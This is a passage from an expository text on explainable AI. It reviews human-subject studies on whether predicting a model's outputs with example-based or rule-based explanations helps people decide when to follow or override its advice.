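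This is richer evidence than a rating, but the researchers did not score how well physicians predicted the model's outputs. This display would also leak the answer in a forward test.

The interface also had an editor, which comes closer to measuring simulatability. Physicians could change the shape of a heartbeat and see how the output changed, which they used to test their ideas about the classifier. If they had to predict the output before seeing it, each edit would be an item in a counterfactual test. Comparing physicians who had the neighbours and the editor with physicians who had only the editor would then show how much the neighbours helped.

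## Whether predicting the model leads to better decisions with it

A physician who can predict how a heartbeat classifier will respond to a change in its input still has to decide whether to believe its output for her patient. Experiments with real decisions are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict a model instead and assume the results also hold for decisions. The few experiments that measured both prediction and decisions give this assumption little support. In one, similar examples helped people catch a system's errors but gave them no advantage in predicting its output. In another, similar examples seemed to make the system easier to predict, but people followed more of its wrong advice.

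### Predicting and following insulin advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples in a simulated app for people with type 1 diabetes. The app uses three facts about a situation, such as planned exercise, alcohol and temperature, to advise a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. The participants did not have diabetes but imagined that they did.

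The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. A rule gave the threshold at which the advice would change. An example-based explanation described two past situations that closely resembled the current one, one where the same advice had proved right and one where the alternative had. These situations are much like the two similar drawings on either side of the border between avocados and pears.

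In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the app's advice. One group also saw rules, another saw examples, and a third saw no explanation. They all then predicted the advice for 30 new situations, without explanations, and named the fact that had decided it. The kind of explanation had no reliable effect on their predictions (*p* = .264). The rules group was better at naming the deciding fact, but the examples group did no better than the group with no explanation (*p* = .796).

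People can get better at naming the deciding fact without getting better at predicting the advice. The app gives only two kinds of advice, so they can predict it correctly for the wrong reason. For example, alcohol and exercise are both reasons for a lower dose, so a participant who thinks exercise was decisive when it was alcohol will still answer "lower".

The lack of an effect on prediction is weak evidence that examples don't help. By a rough calculation, a study with groups of 15 can reliably detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation. The task also left little room for improvement. People without explanations named the deciding fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the advice was too intuitive. They add that people may need more than 18 situations to work out a threshold from examples.

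In the second experiment, 45 other people saw the advice and explanation together and chose the dose themselves. The app now used some wrong thresholds and was right only two-thirds of the time. For instance, the correct dose was higher on days above 26 °C, but the app didn't adjust for heat until 31 °C. Someone who had learned only the app's threshold could predict its advice for a day at 28 °C without noticing that the advice was wrong.

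People followed the advice more often with examples (*p* < .001) or rules (*p* = .049) than without an explanation, but their decisions were not reliably more accurate (*p* = .192). The researchers counted all the advice that people followed, whether right or wrong, but these results suggest that people followed more of both. If they had followed only more of the right advice, their decisions would have improved. If an app is right two-thirds of the time and people follow 10 percentage points more of its advice with no change in accuracy, they must be following 15 points more of the wrong advice and 7.5 points more of the right advice. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations, so the increase in wrong advice followed may have been smaller relative to the increase in right advice.

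Neither prediction nor decisions clearly improved in the two experiments. Because different people took part in each, the results can't show whether people who are good at predicting what the app will do also use its advice well.

### Predicting and judging plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same explanations for both tasks. A simulated AI classified photographs of 24 plates of food by whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One explanation showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers describe the lists as general rules, although they don't state a rule the way the insulin explanations did.

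In the prediction task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no help.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions predicted | 64% | 64% |
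| AI's decisions predicted when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the prediction task (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the decision task (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who had to predict what the AI would do preferred the similar plates, while people who had to make decisions preferred the ingredient lists. The trust ranking also reversed between the two tasks. The two explanations did equally well on prediction and gave similar overall accuracy in decisions, but when the AI was wrong, people with similar plates made correct judgements 15 points more often. The prediction task alone would not have shown that difference. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

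One of the AI's mistakes suggests why examples could help people decide whether to follow its recommendation but not help them predict its decision. The AI mistook a plate of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. When people see the churros beside four plates of fries, they can tell that something is wrong and ignore the recommendation. To predict the AI's decision, they would also have to work out whether it would put the fat content of fries above or below the threshold.

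Buçinca and colleagues offer another explanation, based on effort. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but when making decisions they can skip the explanations and accept its recommendation. Participants in the prediction task found ingredient lists more demanding than similar plates, so people in the decision task may have skipped the lists more often. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task.

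The tie on prediction does not show that either kind of explanation helped, because no group made predictions without explanations. Both kinds may have been equally unhelpful, or even harmful. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that people scored.

Decision accuracy, like fidelity, depends on how often the AI is right. Here the AI was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy was 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63, or about 74%, with similar plates and about 73% with ingredient lists. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, accuracy would be slightly higher with the lists once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. However, the lists' three-point advantage when the AI is right may be due to chance.

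### How people decide to override a model

People can reject wrong advice for reasons that have little to do with predicting the model. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes 26 people who thought aloud as they used a model's outputs. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's output, half with the importance of each feature marked and half with two nearest neighbours, each shown with its true label and the model's output. The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

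Participants overrode the model when they had a strong view of their own, when they disagreed with how it used a feature, or when they saw signs that it was unreliable. One participant ignored an output about a truck driver because he believed truck drivers earn good money. Neighbours could also change people's minds about the case itself. Another participant rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, and so did the biographies of the two neighbours, both professors.

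| Task | Alone | With feature importance | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People made more accurate decisions with neighbours than with feature importance, mainly because they followed fewer wrong outputs. Feature importance seems to have weakened people's confidence in their own judgement. In eight cases in the income task, people had been right on their own but then followed a wrong output when shown feature importance. In five of those, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the model.

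The neighbours' labels helped people notice when the model was wrong. Across both tasks, when the model was wrong about a case, people gave the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it was also wrong about both neighbours, but only nine times out of 33 if it was right about both. People can use the labels this way without knowing why the model makes mistakes or what it would output for another case, so neighbours may improve decisions without helping people predict the model.

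The warning was unusually reliable in this study, because whenever the model was wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the case. The participants were also unusual, since 73% had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. The researchers call their statistics exploratory. Thinking aloud may also have made participants study the neighbours more closely than they otherwise would.

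### Testing the same people on both tasks

Neighbours did less well in a larger experiment that hid their labels. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs using reference pictures. For each photograph, they answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12.

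One group saw only the AI's suggestions. Other groups also saw a heatmap of important pixels, the two nearest training photographs, or those photographs with heatmaps on them. The table shows how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct suggestion, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched to a right suggestion | Kept a right answer |
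|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Neighbours | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Neighbours with heatmaps | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

People who saw neighbours gave up more of their correct answers than people who saw no explanation. If the groups were of similar size, the 9.5-point difference for neighbours alone has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The 16.1-point difference for neighbours with heatmaps is clearer. Neighbours may also have encouraged people to accept correct suggestions, but final accuracy was highest with no explanation.

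The same people then predicted the AI's suggestions for four new photographs. Casolin and colleagues conclude that examples made people rely more on wrong suggestions, even though the examples appeared to make the AI easier to predict. If so, a researcher who tested only prediction would have recommended the explanations that most often led people to abandon correct answers.

However, the apparent gain in prediction may have come from answer leakage. In this part of the experiment, at least one of the two neighbours always belonged to the species the AI had suggested, so a participant could name a neighbour's species without learning anything about how the AI classifies birds. The experiment therefore shows that prediction scores can mislead researchers about reliance, but it is weaker evidence that people who really understand a model rely on it too much.

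The hidden labels may also explain why neighbours did more harm here than in the income and profession tasks. Casolin and colleagues left out the neighbours' true labels and the AI's outputs for them because heatmaps don't contain this information. This made the comparison fairer, but people couldn't see when the AI had misclassified a neighbour. They saw only similar birds, which can make an error look more plausible. The tasks and participants also differed, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that shows the same neighbours with and without labels.

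### Whether prediction is a minimal requirement

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, accept that success at prediction does not guarantee better decisions, but call it a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict a system in a controlled test where they have no other information to rely on, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

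Their experiment does not test this argument. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated classifier would label artificial curves, using heatmaps that marked the part of each curve that mattered. Participants were right 69.0% of the time when the heatmaps were fully correct, and 54.4% of the time, close to guessing, when only 70% of the marked area was correct. They saw no prototypes or neighbours as explanations and made no decisions with the classifier's advice, so the results don't show how well people would predict a model or make decisions with it when given examples.

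One of their results is still a reason for caution about prediction scores in general. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the outputs with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could describe the pattern that the classifier used, so people can evidently predict a system's output without knowing the reason for it. Knowing the reason evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In the insulin experiment, rules helped people name the deciding fact but did not reliably improve their predictions.

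Baer and colleagues' argument is most convincing when people can't judge the answer themselves. Someone who can't read Kannada has little basis for rejecting a classification of a Kannada digit unless she knows something about when the classifier fails. But she could learn that from two neighbours that it misclassified, without being able to predict its output for a new digit. People who know the subject have even less need to predict the model, because they can see that churros are not fries or that a bird has the wrong markings. An explanation that fails a prediction test may therefore still improve decisions by exposing a mistake or showing that the model is unreliable on similar cases.

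If the test doesn't leak the answers, a high simulation score is good evidence that people can predict the model's outputs on inputs like those in the test. This is useful when someone has to act before seeing the output, such as a driver deciding whether to take over before an automated car reaches an unfamiliar bend, though the driver also has to know which action would be safe. The score doesn't show whether people who have seen the output will follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

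To show that examples improve decisions, researchers need to measure decisions separately for right and wrong advice and include a group that sees the advice without examples. Casolin and colleagues had the same people predict the model and make decisions with its advice. This design could also show whether the people who predict the model best are the ones who reject its errors, but four predictions per person are too few to tell good predictors from lucky ones.
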